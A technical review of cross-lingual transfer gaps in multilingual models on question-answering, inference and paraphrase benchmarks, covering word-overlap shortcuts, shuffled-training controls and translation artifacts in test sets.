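The claim holds for XLM-R on exact match, although the printed average is wrong. The paper gives 28.1 for mixed pairs, but the eleven scores in that row average about 24.1, so the drop from 56.8 is 58% rather than 51%. InfoXLM's same-language exact-match average is also slightly off, printed as 58.5 when its row averages 57.9. The F1 averages match their rows to within rounding. The paper's conference record, published in March 2024, lists no correction, and the preprint has only one version.

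Rajaee and Monz also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had evaluated multilingual models on examples that contain more than one language, but Lewis and colleagues had already done so with MLQA. The 2024 study extends this evaluation to more languages and other tasks, and finds a much larger gap.

### Questions in English

Rajaee and Monz found that models usually scored lower when the question and passage were in different languages than when both were in either one of those languages. The exception was English questions. mBERT and XLM-R scored about the same on these as on questions in the passage's own language, whether or not that language was well-resourced.

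This exception accounts for much of English's high across score. XLM-R averages 70.8 when the question and passage are in the same non-English language. If it did as well on those passages with English questions, those ten cells would also average 70.8. The 20 cells that pair English with another language average 58.1, so the ten with English passages would have to average about 45. For mBERT, the same reasoning gives about 62 with English questions and 52 with English passages.

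This asymmetry is hard to explain if the gap measures only whether a model connects the words of two languages. In the precipitation example, a model has to link "ice crystals" with "Eiskristallen" whether the question is in English and the passage in German or the reverse. XLM-R seems to make the link in the first case but often to miss the answer in the second, although it answers German questions about German passages well. More likely, fine-tuning taught it to handle English questions, and it handles questions in other languages reliably only when the passage is in the same language.

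Rajaee and Monz speculate instead that the pattern arises because SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which also supplied some of the models' pretraining text. But XLM-R was pretrained mainly on general web text, and familiarity with the passages would not obviously favour English questions over English passages. Neither explanation accounts for InfoXLM, which received the same English fine-tuning but showed the opposite pattern, with the passage's language mattering more than the question's. Rajaee and Monz attribute this to the central place of English in InfoXLM's translated training data.

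### Pretraining on translated text

Because InfoXLM started as XLM-R, comparing the two is fairly close to a controlled test of what translated text contributes. InfoXLM's same-language average was only 1.8 points higher than XLM-R's, while its mixed-language average was 27.7 points higher. Training on translations removed about three quarters of the gap between the same-language and mixed-language averages.

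All of InfoXLM's translated pairs had English on one side, so we might expect the benefit to be limited to pairs that include English. We can check this with the published scores by removing the 20 mixed-language cells that involve English and averaging the other 90. We can calculate the drop in score from mismatched languages the same way.

| | mBERT | XLM-R | InfoXLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean F1, mixed pairs with English | 57.0 | 58.1 | 73.8 |
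| Mean F1, mixed pairs without English | 41.3 | 32.0 | 62.4 |
| Mismatch cost, pairs with English | 16.4 | 19.4 | 5.1 |
| Mismatch cost, pairs without English | 21.1 | 38.8 | 10.3 |

InfoXLM's F1 was 15.7 points higher than XLM-R's on pairs with English and 30.4 points higher on pairs without it. InfoXLM still does better with English, but learning to match languages such as Hindi and Chinese with English must have brought them closer to each other too.

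That is good evidence that translated text helps, but it doesn't show how. InfoXLM kept a training objective from XLM that puts a sentence and its translation in one input, so the model saw many inputs that change language halfway through. XLM-R saw such inputs only by accident. Some of the improvement could come from familiarity with the format.

### Inference and paraphrase

Rajaee and Monz ran the same comparison on the inference test XNLI, which pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and on PAWS-X, in which a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. XNLI covers fifteen languages and PAWS-X seven. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

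| Model | XNLI within | XNLI across | PAWS-X within | PAWS-X across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 65.7 | 54.5 | 81.4 | 69.2 |
| XLM-R | 74.2 | 64.8 | 85.7 | 69.2 |
| InfoXLM | 75.4 | 70.3 | 86.2 | 78.0 |

InfoXLM again had the smallest gap on both tasks, at 5.1 points on XNLI and 8.2 on PAWS-X. XLM-R lost less than mBERT on XNLI (9.4 points against 11.2) but more on PAWS-X (16.5 against 12.2). Nearly all the loss came from pairs for which the right answer was yes. When the two sentences were in different languages, mBERT's accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis follows fell from 61.3 to 22.3, while its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose slightly, from 67.3 to 70.5. On PAWS-X, accuracy on true paraphrases fell from 81.4 to 45.7, while accuracy on the other pairs rose from 82.9 to 88.3. So the models tended to answer no when the languages differed, probably because sentences in different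 languages share few words and the models had learned from English training to treat shared words as a sign of yes. On XNLI, InfoXLM improves on XLM-R by about 5.2 points both with English and without it, which doesn't support Rajaee and Monz's claim that the translated training data mostly helped pairs with English.

### Fine-tuning on mixed pairs

Rajaee and Monz also tested whether fine-tuning on mixed-language examples would close the gap, but they did so on XNLI, not on question answering. For each of the 30 ordered pairs of English, German, Greek, Spanish, Turkish and Arabic, they fine-tuned mBERT on examples with the premise in one language and the hypothesis in the other, and compared the resulting model with mBERT fine-tuned on English alone.

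Training on Spanish premises with German hypotheses raised accuracy on that combination from 61.8 to 76.4. On the reverse combination, German premises with Spanish hypotheses, accuracy fell from 65.3 to 43.1, not far above the 33 expected from guessing among three labels. Over all 225 combinations of XNLI's fifteen languages, accuracy rose only from 55.3 to 56.4.

The other pairs behaved similarly. Averaged over the 30 models, accuracy on the combination used in training rose from 58.4 to 67.1, while accuracy on the reversed combination fell from 58.4 to 45.8. The average over all combinations fell from 55.3 to 54.7. Accuracy on the reversed combination improved in only five cases, all with Arabic as the language of the hypotheses in training, and there is no obvious reason for this in Rajaee and Monz's results.

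Rajaee and Monz's experiment supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that multilingual models cannot carry knowledge between languages even after training on mixed examples. A model that only ever sees Spanish first and German second can learn rules that depend on that order, and the collapse on reversed pairs suggests that it did. Carrino and colleagues' question answering experiment, described earlier, combined four languages in every possible way, so no such rule would have worked, and this training halved mBERT's gap on MLQA. The two studies differ in task as well as in training data, and nobody has shown that mixed training fails on XQuAD.

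### Why mBERT loses twice as much as on MLQA

One model, mBERT, appears in the studies of both test sets.

| Model | Test set | Within | Across | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | MLQA, 7 languages | 57.7 | 47.2 | 10.5 |
| mBERT | XQuAD, 11 languages | 64.4 | 44.2 | 20.2 |
| XLM | MLQA, 7 languages | 61.6 | 53.4 | 8.2 |
| InfoXLM | XQuAD, 11 languages | 73.8 | 64.5 | 9.3 |

mBERT loses almost twice as much on XQuAD as on MLQA, while the models pretrained on translated pairs lose 8 to 9 points on either set. The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because XLM and InfoXLM are different models. Their similar gaps could be a coincidence.

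The sets cover different languages. XQuAD includes all seven of MLQA's and adds Greek, Russian, Thai and Turkish, and for mBERT the mismatch cost is highest for Thai. The published scores allow a partial check of how much this matters. Let A be mBERT's average mismatch cost over the 21 pairs among the seven shared languages, and c its average over the six pairs among the four added ones. We can add up the costs of all pairs that involve each shared language, do the same for the added languages, and subtract. The 28 pairs that join a shared language to an added one appear once in each total and cancel, while the remaining pairs appear twice. Dividing by two leaves:

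$$21A - 6c = 222, \quad\text{so}\quad A \approx 10.6 + 0.29\,c$$

A would match the 10.5 points on MLQA only if mBERT lost no points when Greek is mixed with Thai or Russian with Turkish. If it loses about 20 points, the average over all pairs, then A is about 16. The added languages would then explain roughly 4 of the 10 extra points, leaving 6 unexplained.

On the seven languages that XQuAD and MLQA share, mBERT averages 68.5 on XQuAD when the question and passage are in the same language, 10.8 points higher than on MLQA. If A is about 16, it averages about 52 on XQuAD when the languages differ, only about 5 points higher than on MLQA. XQuAD is therefore easier than MLQA for mBERT, but mostly in the same-language case.

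Word overlap between questions and passages could produce this pattern. MLQA excluded questions that largely repeated the matched sentence, while SQuAD, the source of XQuAD's questions, only discouraged copying. If more of XQuAD's questions repeat the passage's wording, models lose more help when the question and passage are in different languages. Neither study compared this overlap in the two datasets.

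The passages differ too. MLQA uses Wikipedia text as editors left it, which sometimes keeps foreign names in their original spelling. For instance, a Chinese passage about a university campus gives the name of its library in Chinese and then adds "Powell Library" in Latin letters, which would match the name in an English question about the library. XQuAD's translators had to transliterate names, which probably removed some of these clues from passages in other scripts. Nobody has tested how much this contributes.

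Differences in fine-tuning seem a less likely cause. Artetxe and colleagues also fine-tuned mBERT on SQuAD and tested it on same-language pairs in XQuAD. Their average outside English was 62.6, against 62.4 for Rajaee and Monz, though their English score was 4.4 points higher. On MLQA, Carrino and colleagues repeated the mBERT test and found a gap close to the original. This report has no second measurement of the mixed-language scores that make the XQuAD gap so large.

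The unfamiliar format of mixed pairs can't alone explain the difference between the sets, because mBERT wasn't trained on such pairs in either study. The most direct test would run one fine-tuned model on both sets, using only the seven shared languages and leaving out the XQuAD questions that copy the passage. Neither Lewis and colleagues nor Rajaee and Monz did this, but Rajaee and Monz tested the influence of wording on XQuAD by measuring how close the words shared by question and passage are to the answer, and by training models on questions with their words in random order.

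## Training on shuffled questions: how much of the score is word matching

Questions in reading tests often repeat words from the sentence that answers them. In the precipitation passage, the question's words "ice crystals" come directly before the answer, "within a cloud", so a model could find those words and mark a nearby phrase that could be a place, without working out what the droplets and crystals do. When the question and passage are in different languages, most of these repeated words disappear, so this shortcut mostly stops working.

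SQuAD gives a model many chances to learn word matching as a shortcut. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports a 53% word overlap between SQuAD questions and their passages, compared with 46% for another English reading test with questions and passages of similar length. These figures include common words such as "the", so the overlap in useful words is lower.

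Models seem to use the words that a question shares with its passage. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, fine-tuned BERT, the English model on which mBERT is based, separately on five English datasets and ran all five models on every test set. The more of a question's words appeared in the passage, the more of the five models answered it correctly. When the passage held no answer, fewer models recognised this if the word overlap was high.

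### Two readings of the drop

Two studies compared same-language with mixed-language pairs and drew opposite conclusions about word matching. Lewis and colleagues took XLM's modest drop on MLQA as a sign that its matching was "more nuanced and robust" than it might appear. Rajaee and Monz took the much larger drops on XQuAD as a sign that models transfer mostly biases and quirks of the training data, especially to languages with little text.

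Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of models and questions. The steep losses occurred in mBERT and XLM-R, which, unlike XLM, had not seen translated sentence pairs in pretraining. MLQA also excludes questions that largely repeat the matched sentence, so models tested on it had fewer repeated words to lose.

The size of the drop can't settle the dispute, because the unfamiliar format of mixed pairs could also contribute to it. Rajaee and Monz therefore looked for more direct evidence of the shortcut.

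### How far the repeated words are from the answer

Rajaee and Monz argue that high overlap is not a shortcut in itself, since a question and the passage that answers it will naturally share words. For each question word that also occurs in the passage, they counted the distance from that word to the centre of the answer, and averaged these distances for each question. In the sentence that answers the precipitation question, "crystals" is two words from the centre of the answer, "ice" is three and "droplets" is twelve, which average just under six. If a question shares no words with its passage, they set the distance to the maximum passage length, which appears to be 384 tokens.

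For each language, they then compared the fifth of items with a model's highest F1 scores to the fifth with its lowest. For mBERT, the average distance was about twice as large in the lowest-scoring fifth, and this pattern held across languages.

This is good evidence that nearby repeats are associated with correct answers, but the factor of two is hard to interpret. Suppose the shared words, where there are any, are 40 words from the answer on average in both groups, and 12% of the hardest items have none. Those items count as 384 each, which raises the hardest group's average to about 81. A small number of items with no shared words could therefore produce the whole difference. Items with distant repeats may also be harder for other reasons, such as a longer passage. The shortcut explanation predicts that the items models get wrong once the languages differ are those with nearby repeats,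 and the comparison doesn't show this.

### Inference pairs that should get a yes

On the inference test XNLI, models tended to miss entailment, where the hypothesis follows from the premise, when the two were in different languages. English training had probably taught them to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. XLM-R's accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 63.4% to 45.3%, and InfoXLM's from 63.5% to 50.8%.

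Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, traced the link between shared words and "entailment" to fine-tuning. They tested English BERT before fine-tuning by turning the task into a fill-in-the-blank sentence, and found little bias towards either label. The bias appeared after training on as few as 16 examples.

However, all three multilingual models were trained on the same English examples, and they were almost equally accurate on same-language entailment pairs. When the languages differed, accuracy fell by 39 points for mBERT, 18 for XLM-R and 13 for InfoXLM. The bias in the training data can't explain these differences, so the models must differ in how well they connect sentences across languages.

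The overlap explanation fits the paraphrase test PAWS-X less well. By design, the two sentences in every pair share most of their words, so a model gains nothing in training from treating overlap as a sign of "yes". mBERT's accuracy on true paraphrases still fell by more than 40% when the two sentences were in different languages. Rajaee and Monz suggest that the bias could come from pretraining, or from repeated two- and three-word sequences in the training data. For the inference test, they also consider whether models respond more to the two sentences being in the same language than to what they mean, in which case the loss of shared words would matter less than the change of language.

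### Fine-tuning on shuffled questions

As a control in the 2024 study, Rajaee and Monz fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R on SQuAD with the words of every question in random order, leaving the passages and marked answers unchanged. The precipitation question might become "crystals form where ice droplets to water precipitation collide do with". They tested the models on XQuAD's normal questions. For inference and paraphrase, they shuffled the words of both sentences in each training pair and again tested on normal text. The table gives F1 for question answering and accuracy for the other two tasks.

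| Task | Model | Within, normal training | Within, shuffled | Across, normal training | Across, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | mBERT | 64.4 | 62.8 | 44.2 | 40.6 |
| Question answering | XLM-R | 72.0 | 70.5 | 36.8 | 38.3 |
| Inference | mBERT | 65.7 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 52.4 |
| Inference | XLM-R | 74.2 | 71.3 | 64.8 | 61.9 |
| Paraphrase | mBERT | 81.4 | 55.4 | 69.2 | 56.1 |
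| Paraphrase | XLM-R | 85.7 | 55.1 | 69.2 | 55.2 |

On question answering, shuffling lowered both models' scores by about 1.5 points on same-language pairs. On mixed pairs, mBERT lost 3.6 points and XLM-R gained 1.5. On paraphrase, both models' scores collapsed. The published scores for each class imply that about 55% of the test pairs are not paraphrases, so a model would score about 55 by always answering "no".

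We should expect the paraphrase collapse. "The museum lent the painting to the gallery" and "the gallery lent the painting to the museum" contain the same words, and only word order distinguishes their meanings. If we shuffle both sentences, nothing in the training example explains its label. So the control does detect tasks that can't be learned without word order.

Rajaee and Monz conclude that the models rely more on surface patterns than on understanding, and that the inference and question-answering test sets may not be good enough to measure cross-lingual ability. They suggest reporting the score on such a control as a second baseline alongside chance. That is sensible, but the experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion about the models.

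### A result about SQuAD

The English scores barely fell either, from 84.5 to 82.5 for mBERT and from 84.2 to 82.8 for XLM-R. The transfer gap, which we recomputed, was also nearly the same after normal and shuffled training, at 22.1 and 21.7 for mBERT and 13.4 and 13.5 for XLM-R. If word order in the questions hardly matters for learning SQuAD in English, shuffling it would have little effect on the German or Hindi scores.

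Across twenty large language models and three benchmarks, Bajpai and colleagues found that accuracy in other languages rises almost linearly with accuracy in the source language (R² above 0.94). Their models and tests are very different from those in the XQuAD experiments, but the pattern also suggests that a change in training that barely lowers the English score will usually barely lower the others.

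English-only studies had already found that word order matters little for some tasks. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) reports the same kind of control, with fine-tuning on shuffled text and testing on normal text. Accuracy fell only slightly on two tasks, including QNLI, which is built from SQuAD's questions, and noticeably on the rest. In *Out of Order* (2020), extra training made an English model more sensitive to word order but raised its F1 on SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions, only from 80.62 to 81.08.

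Sen and Saffari also found that bad training data lowers scores on SQuAD unusually little. They replaced the answers to half of the answerable training questions with random strings from the same passages. F1 on SQuAD's answerable questions fell from 78.5 to 73.9, while on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with much longer passages, it fell from 46.8 to 10.9. Even with 90% of the answers random, the SQuAD model reached 32.1. Sen and Saffari concluded that some questions can be answered without reading comprehension. Another possibility is that the model learned from the thousands of correct answers that remained, since it would not learn any consistent pattern from random strings.

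### What a shuffled question still teaches

The shuffled precipitation question still contains "where", "ice" and "crystals", and many readers could answer it. It also comes with an intact passage and the correct answer. From such examples, a model can learn that the answer is a short span, that "where" calls for a place, and that the span should relate to the other words in the question. This is some knowledge of the task, although Rajaee and Monz write that the shuffled data gives the model no meaningful knowledge of it.

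The score depends heavily on the words themselves. When Sen and Saffari cut each SQuAD test question to its first half, F1 fell from 75.6 to 36.4. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tests words and order separately in a different setting, where reasoning models extract an answer from a written chain of reasoning for a mathematics competition. Accuracy was 62% to 90% when the chain's words were shuffled, but 0% to 3% when they were replaced with random words. Rajaee and Monz did not try the corresponding control, fine-tuning on questions made of random words, which would show how much of the score needs no link between question and passage. *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2019) also used shuffled training questions, and its narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. It argues that success on shuffled text shows only that the model can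 do without correct syntax, because the keywords survive.

The models had also learned to read normal sentences in pretraining. Shuffling does change how a model encodes a sentence. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how different models encode the same sentences. The similarity between their encodings was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 when one model received a paraphrase and 0.22 when one received the words in random order. In the control, mBERT and XLM-R were therefore probably trained on inputs that they encoded quite differently from ordinary questions. They still answered ordinary questions nearly as well, which suggests that pretraining supplied much of the ability to read them.

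### Matching by meaning

A model can match words by meaning as well as by spelling. If it encodes "ice crystals" and "Eiskristalle" in nearly the same way, it can find the passage words closest in meaning to the question's words and choose a phrase beside them. This is still shallow reading, but it works across languages and depends on a shared representation. The shuffled-question control cannot separate the two kinds of matching, because both still work when the question's words are out of order.

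Mixed-language pairs can show, at least in part, whether a model connects words across languages. After training on shuffled questions, mBERT scored 40.6 on these pairs, where most of the words repeated between question and passage were gone. Names, numerals and guesses based on the type of question account for some of that score. The rest must come from connecting words in one language with words in another.

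Words spelled the same in the question and passage also can't explain why XLM-R did so much better on XQuAD with English questions than with English passages, since such words are about equally rare whichever of the two is in English. *Investigating Post-pretraining Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2021) reports a similar difference for English paired with Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Korean. XLM-R averaged 45.6 F1 with English questions and 25.6 with English passages.

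In the same study, training on augmented data raised these averages to 52.8 and 40.6. The gain was twice as large in the direction where the model had been weaker, which suggests that some of the original drop in score came from a lack of relevant training. This agrees with evidence from Carrino and colleagues, whose mBERT often had the right answer to a mixed pair among its top ten candidates but did not rank it first. A model that can no longer use a shortcut may still have the knowledge to answer, so a low score on mixed pairs is weak evidence that it lacks meanings shared across languages.

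### Similar tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the 2024 control or repeated it on a newer multilingual model. Rajaee and Monz report it only for mBERT and XLM-R. InfoXLM would have been a more interesting case because it had by far the smallest gap.

Related tests on large language models shuffle the text at test time instead of in training. In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024), shuffling the words of the supporting facts had very little effect on the models' answers, and the paper suggests that the models may restore the word order internally. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* found that a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version had nearly the same tolerance for shuffling, so this tolerance does not seem to come from fine-tuning on a flawed dataset like SQuAD.

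In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) asked models to find one relevant sentence in a long English text. With 32,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.5 when the question repeated words from that sentence and 56.2 when it didn't. Models did well on short texts without the repeated words, so they knew how the words in the question and the sentence were related. Restoring the repeated words through the answer options brought the score back to 93.1. A large model can therefore lose much of its score when the repeated words are removed, even when everything is in one language it knows well.

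The closest recent evidence across languages comes from da Silva and Eicher, who kept the question in English and changed the language of the passage. Their five models lost the most on questions that asked for a literal detail or for facts gathered from several places, rather than on those that required the deepest understanding. Literal questions are the most likely to repeat the passage's wording, so this is what the shortcut explanation predicts. But scoring could produce the same pattern. The reference answers are in English, so a model with an English passage can copy the exact words, while a model with a Nepali passage has to translate them and may choose others. That would lower F1 even if the model had understood the passage perfectly.

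## Translated test sets and the choice of training language

Most parallel test sets were written in English and then translated into other languages. A model fine-tuned on English data learns from text that English speakers wrote. The English test contains the same kind of text, but the German or Hindi test contains translations. The model may lose points on the translations because they differ from its training data, even if it reads German as well as English.

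Suppose a model handles every language equally well and transfers perfectly between them, but scores 4 points lower on translated text than on original text. On a test written in English and translated into Spanish, it might score 90 in English and 86 in Spanish, a transfer gap of 4. On a test written in Spanish and translated into English, it would score 86 in English and 90 in Spanish, a gap of −4.

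### Translate-train and translate-test

Researchers usually compare zero-shot transfer with two baselines that rely on machine translation. In translate-train, they translate the English training set into the target language and fine-tune a multilingual model on it. In translate-test, they fine-tune a model on the original English data and translate each test item into English, so the model can be English-only. If zero-shot transfer doesn't beat translate-test, multilingual pretraining has added little beyond what machine translation can provide.

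Both baselines are hard to apply to extractive question answering because the answer is a span of a particular passage. Translate-train requires finding the marked answer in the translated passage. In translate-test, the model marks an English span, and a word-alignment program maps it back to the original text.

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, ran translate-test on MLQA with RoBERTa, the English-only counterpart of XLM-R. RoBERTa averaged 61.8 F1 over the seven languages, against 72.7 for XLM-R large with zero-shot transfer. In Hindi the scores were 42.7 and 71.6. Some of this shortfall probably comes from mapping answers back to the original language, so translate-test is a weaker baseline here than on tasks where the answer is a label.

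### Training on translated text

The main experiment in the 2020 paper used the inference test XNLI. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre machine-translated the English training set into Finnish or Spanish and then back into English, which gave them a paraphrase of each example that kept its label. They fine-tuned XLM-R on the paraphrases and tested it on the normal XNLI items. They also trained it on the Finnish and Spanish translations. The table gives accuracy on XNLI's development set, averaged over five training runs.

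| Training text | English | Mean of 14 other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 90.4 | 80.4 | 10.0 |
| English, via Spanish and back | 90.2 | 82.6 | 7.6 |
| English, via Finnish and back | 89.5 | 82.7 | 6.8 |
| Finnish translation | 90.2 | 82.9 | 7.3 |

Translating the English training data into Finnish and back cut the transfer gap by about a third, although the model still trained only on English examples. Most of the change came from better scores in the other languages, and 0.9 points came from a lower English score.

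A comparison on English test items separates the effect of language from that of translation. XLM-R was tested on XNLI items machine-translated into English. It averaged 81.3 when trained on English that had been translated into Finnish and back, 80.5 when trained on Finnish, and 77.9 when trained on original English. Training in a different language therefore lowered the average by 0.8 points, while training on original instead of translated text lowered it by 3.4.

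To check whether these gains came from some general benefit of paraphrasing, such as more robust training, the team built a Spanish test set the same size as XNLI's development set. Native speakers wrote the items in Spanish, and professionals translated them into English. Training on translated text improved XLM-R's score on the English translations by about 1 point, but changed its score on the original Spanish by at most 0.4 points.

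The Spanish set also reverses the transfer gap. XLM-R, fine-tuned on original English, scored 81.0 on the Spanish items and 77.5 on their English translations, a 3.5-point advantage for Spanish even though the model had never seen the task in that language. On XNLI, where English is the original, the same model scored 5.0 points lower in Spanish than in English. Averaging the two gaps gives a difference of about 0.8 points in favor of English. This is a rough estimate of the English–Spanish gap without the effect of translation direction, because the two sets contain different kinds of text.

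### How translation reduces word overlap

XNLI's translators worked on the premise and the hypothesis separately, so a translated pair can lose a shared word without changing in meaning. For example, if the premise says that a shop closes at noon and the hypothesis says that the shop is shut in the afternoon, one Spanish translator might write "tienda" for "shop" and another "comercio".

Models tend to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, so they should predict entailment too rarely when translation reduces the number of words that paired sentences share. A third of XNLI's items are labeled entailment. XLM-R predicted that label for 32.4% of the English items but only 27.0% of the items in other languages. After training on English that had been translated into Finnish and back, it predicted entailment for 33.1% of the items in other languages, because the training pairs had lost overlap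 in the same way as the test pairs.

The team then adjusted the model trained on the original text so that it predicted each label in the correct proportion for each language, which raised its average accuracy from 81.0 to 82.4. The adjustment uses the true proportions of the test labels, so it isn't a fair way to improve a score, but the gain shows that skewed predictions accounted for part of the loss. On English stress tests, the model trained on round-trip text resisted misleading word overlap better (76.7 against 67.3) but was much worse at recognising antonyms (60.6 against 78.4), so training on translations doesn't make a model better in general.

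Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre concluded that researchers had overestimated the transfer gap on XNLI and that XLM-R generalises across languages considerably better than its scores indicate. The evidence for XNLI is strong, because changing the kind of training text narrowed the gap, and the gain disappeared on original Spanish. The experiments also weaken the usual explanation for the success of translate-train, which is that the training and test languages match. Training on translated Finnish helped XLM-R on the Spanish XNLI items almost as much as training on translated Spanish (86.9 against 87.3), so most of the benefit over original English came from using translated text.

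### A much smaller effect on question answering

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre saw no clear improvement on MLQA from training XLM-R on translated data. The model averaged 72.7 F1 after training on the original English, 72.8 on English back-translated through Spanish, 72.2 on English back-translated through Finnish, 72.9 on a Spanish translation and 72.4 on a Finnish translation. The transfer gap was 13.3 points with the original English and 12.8 with the English back-translated through Spanish.

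On XQuAD the average rose from 79.0 to at most 79.5, which was reported as inconclusive. The Finnish translation narrowed the gap between English and the other ten languages from 10.2 points to 7.7, but 1.9 of those 2.5 points came from a lower English score.

They attribute the difference between the tasks to how translators worked. In both question-answering sets, translators saw each question alongside the text that answers it, so they could use the same word in both places. Translate-test on MLQA fits this explanation. There, the machine translated questions and passages separately, and training on English via Spanish helped RoBERTa consistently, though only by 0.6 points. We should therefore not extend the conclusion about XNLI to question answering. The large gaps on MLQA and XQuAD mostly remain after the correction that worked on XNLI.

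### Splitting the transfer gap into parts

Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, proposed a way to estimate how much of a gap comes from translation and how much from the model. Let acc(T, E) be a multilingual model's accuracy after fine-tuning on text T and testing on text E. Write *en* for original English, *es* for a Spanish translation of it, and *bt* for that Spanish text translated back into English. The four parts are:

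$$\text{information lost} = \frac{acc(en,en) - acc(bt,bt)}{2}$$

$$\text{shift} = \frac{acc(bt,bt) - acc(en,bt)}{2}$$

$$\text{weaker Spanish} = acc(en,en) - acc(es,es) - \text{information lost}$$

$$\text{misalignment} = acc(es,es) - acc(en,es) - \text{shift}$$

In the first formula, the training and test text match in both terms, so any loss should come from information removed by translation, such as a distinction that Spanish or the translation system did not preserve. In the second, the test text stays the same and only the training text changes, which isolates the loss caused by a mismatch between training and test text. Both formulas divide by two because round-trip text has been translated twice, and the method assumes that each translation caused the same loss.

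The third formula compares a model trained and tested in Spanish with one trained and tested in English, after removing the loss caused by translation. The remaining difference measures how much weaker the model is in Spanish than in English. The last formula compares the scores of Spanish-trained and English-trained models on the same Spanish test, again after removing the effect of translation. It measures how much performance is lost when the model has to transfer the skill from English to Spanish.

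The 2020 scores for XLM-R on XNLI contain everything needed to apply the formulas to Spanish.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | Original English | 90.4 |
| English via Spanish | English translated back from Spanish | 86.3 |
| Original English | English translated back from Spanish | 84.2 |
| Spanish translation | Spanish | 87.3 |
| Original English | Spanish | 85.5 |

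The transfer gap is 90.4 − 85.5 = 4.9 points. Information lost is (90.4 − 86.3)/2 = 2.05 and shift is (86.3 − 84.2)/2 = 1.05. Weaker Spanish is 90.4 − 87.3 − 2.05 = 1.05, and misalignment is 87.3 − 85.5 − 1.05 = 0.75. The four parts always add up to the gap, because information lost and shift are each subtracted once and added once. On this estimate, translation accounts for 3.1 of the 4.9 points, and misalignment, the failure to carry the skill from English to Spanish, accounts for only 0.75.

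The halving is the weakest step in this estimate. People translated XNLI's test items into Spanish, and a machine translated them back. If the human translators lost no information, the machine would account for all 4.1 points of the round-trip loss, and weaker Spanish would account for 3.1 points instead of 1.05. The parts are also small enough for differences between training runs to matter. The estimate supports the view that translation contributes to the gap, but the exact shares are unreliable.

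XLM-R also does slightly worse in English than RoBERTa, scoring 90.4 against 91.2 on the same items. Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues count this difference as a further weakness of the multilingual model, since translate-test can avoid it by using RoBERTa. The 4.9 points do not include this difference, because they come from comparing XLM-R only with itself.

They applied the method to six classification tasks and fifteen target languages. In most tasks, misalignment was small compared with the gap in the model's knowledge of the target language, which was much larger for languages with little text. Translation did the most damage to multiple-choice science questions, which contain technical terms and short answers that are hard to translate without context. It did little damage to a task about choosing the ending of a simple story.

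The best baseline varied for the same reasons. With a strong English-only model and improved translation, translate-test reached 86.7% on XNLI, against 84.3% for translate-train and 80.1% for zero-shot transfer. On predicting star ratings for product reviews, translate-train scored slightly higher, at 60.8% against 59.2% for translate-test. All six tasks involve predicting a label or making a choice, so the study does not show how much each factor would contribute to a gap on extractive question answering.

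### Translation effects in tests of large language models

Many newer tests for large language models are machine translations of English multiple-choice sets. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, examined such tests in 20 European languages. In one French item, the translator turned "Wrong", a moral judgement, into "Faux", which means factually false. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on items with a translation error, after controlling for whether the model solved the English version and for oddities in the English text. The size of the effect is uncertain because language models labelled the errors, and even the best agreed only moderately with professional translators. Removing the estimated effect changed models' scores much more than their ranking.

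Translation can also raise a score by leaving traces of English that make the items easier for a model trained mostly on English. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, found no consistent sign of this effect in Chinese. When they had a language model rewrite the Chinese items in more natural wording, with content and answers unchanged, accuracy rose by about 10 points on items with many traces of English and fell by 1.5 points on items with few. In that test, awkward translation mostly lowered scores. However, the samples were small, and the paper's different estimates of the effect disagreed.

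Translated tests also keep the topics that English test writers chose, even when the translation is perfect. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a second paper by Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, compared a translated English knowledge test with tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The two kinds of test ranked 29 models similarly where they covered similar school subjects, with a rank correlation of up to 0.89. The correlation was 0.51 for facts about Sweden, though that test also differed in requiring open-ended answers. A small transfer gap on translated items is therefore weak evidence about performance on questions that speakers of the other language would write themselves.

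### Fine-tuning in German or Russian

The choice of training language also affects the gap. Turc and colleagues tested whether English is the best choice by fine-tuning mBERT and mT5, a multilingual model that generates text, on the same examples in different languages. The training data was machine-translated for every language except English.

On XNLI, training mBERT on German instead of English brought its scores in the fifteen test languages an average of 2.0 percentage points closer to those of a model trained in each test language. For mT5 the gain was 2.2 points. Russian training did about as well. The table shows mBERT's F1 on XQuAD, with question and passage in the same language, after training on 80,000 SQuAD questions in each of three languages.

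| Training language | Score in training language | Mean of the other ten | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.2 | 57.9 | 24.3 |
| German | 72.9 | 59.5 | 13.4 |
| Russian | 73.2 | 60.9 | 12.3 |

Judged by the transfer gap, switching from English to Russian halves the problem. But the scores in the other ten languages improved by only 3 points on average, and the remaining 9 points came from a lower score in the training language. This is Turc and colleagues' objection to the formula in XTREME. Let Ē_S be the average score of the model trained in S over the languages other than S. The difference between two gaps is then:

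$$gap(S) - gap(en) = \left[E(M_S,S) - E(M_{en},en)\right] - \left[\bar{E}_S - \bar{E}_{en}\right]$$

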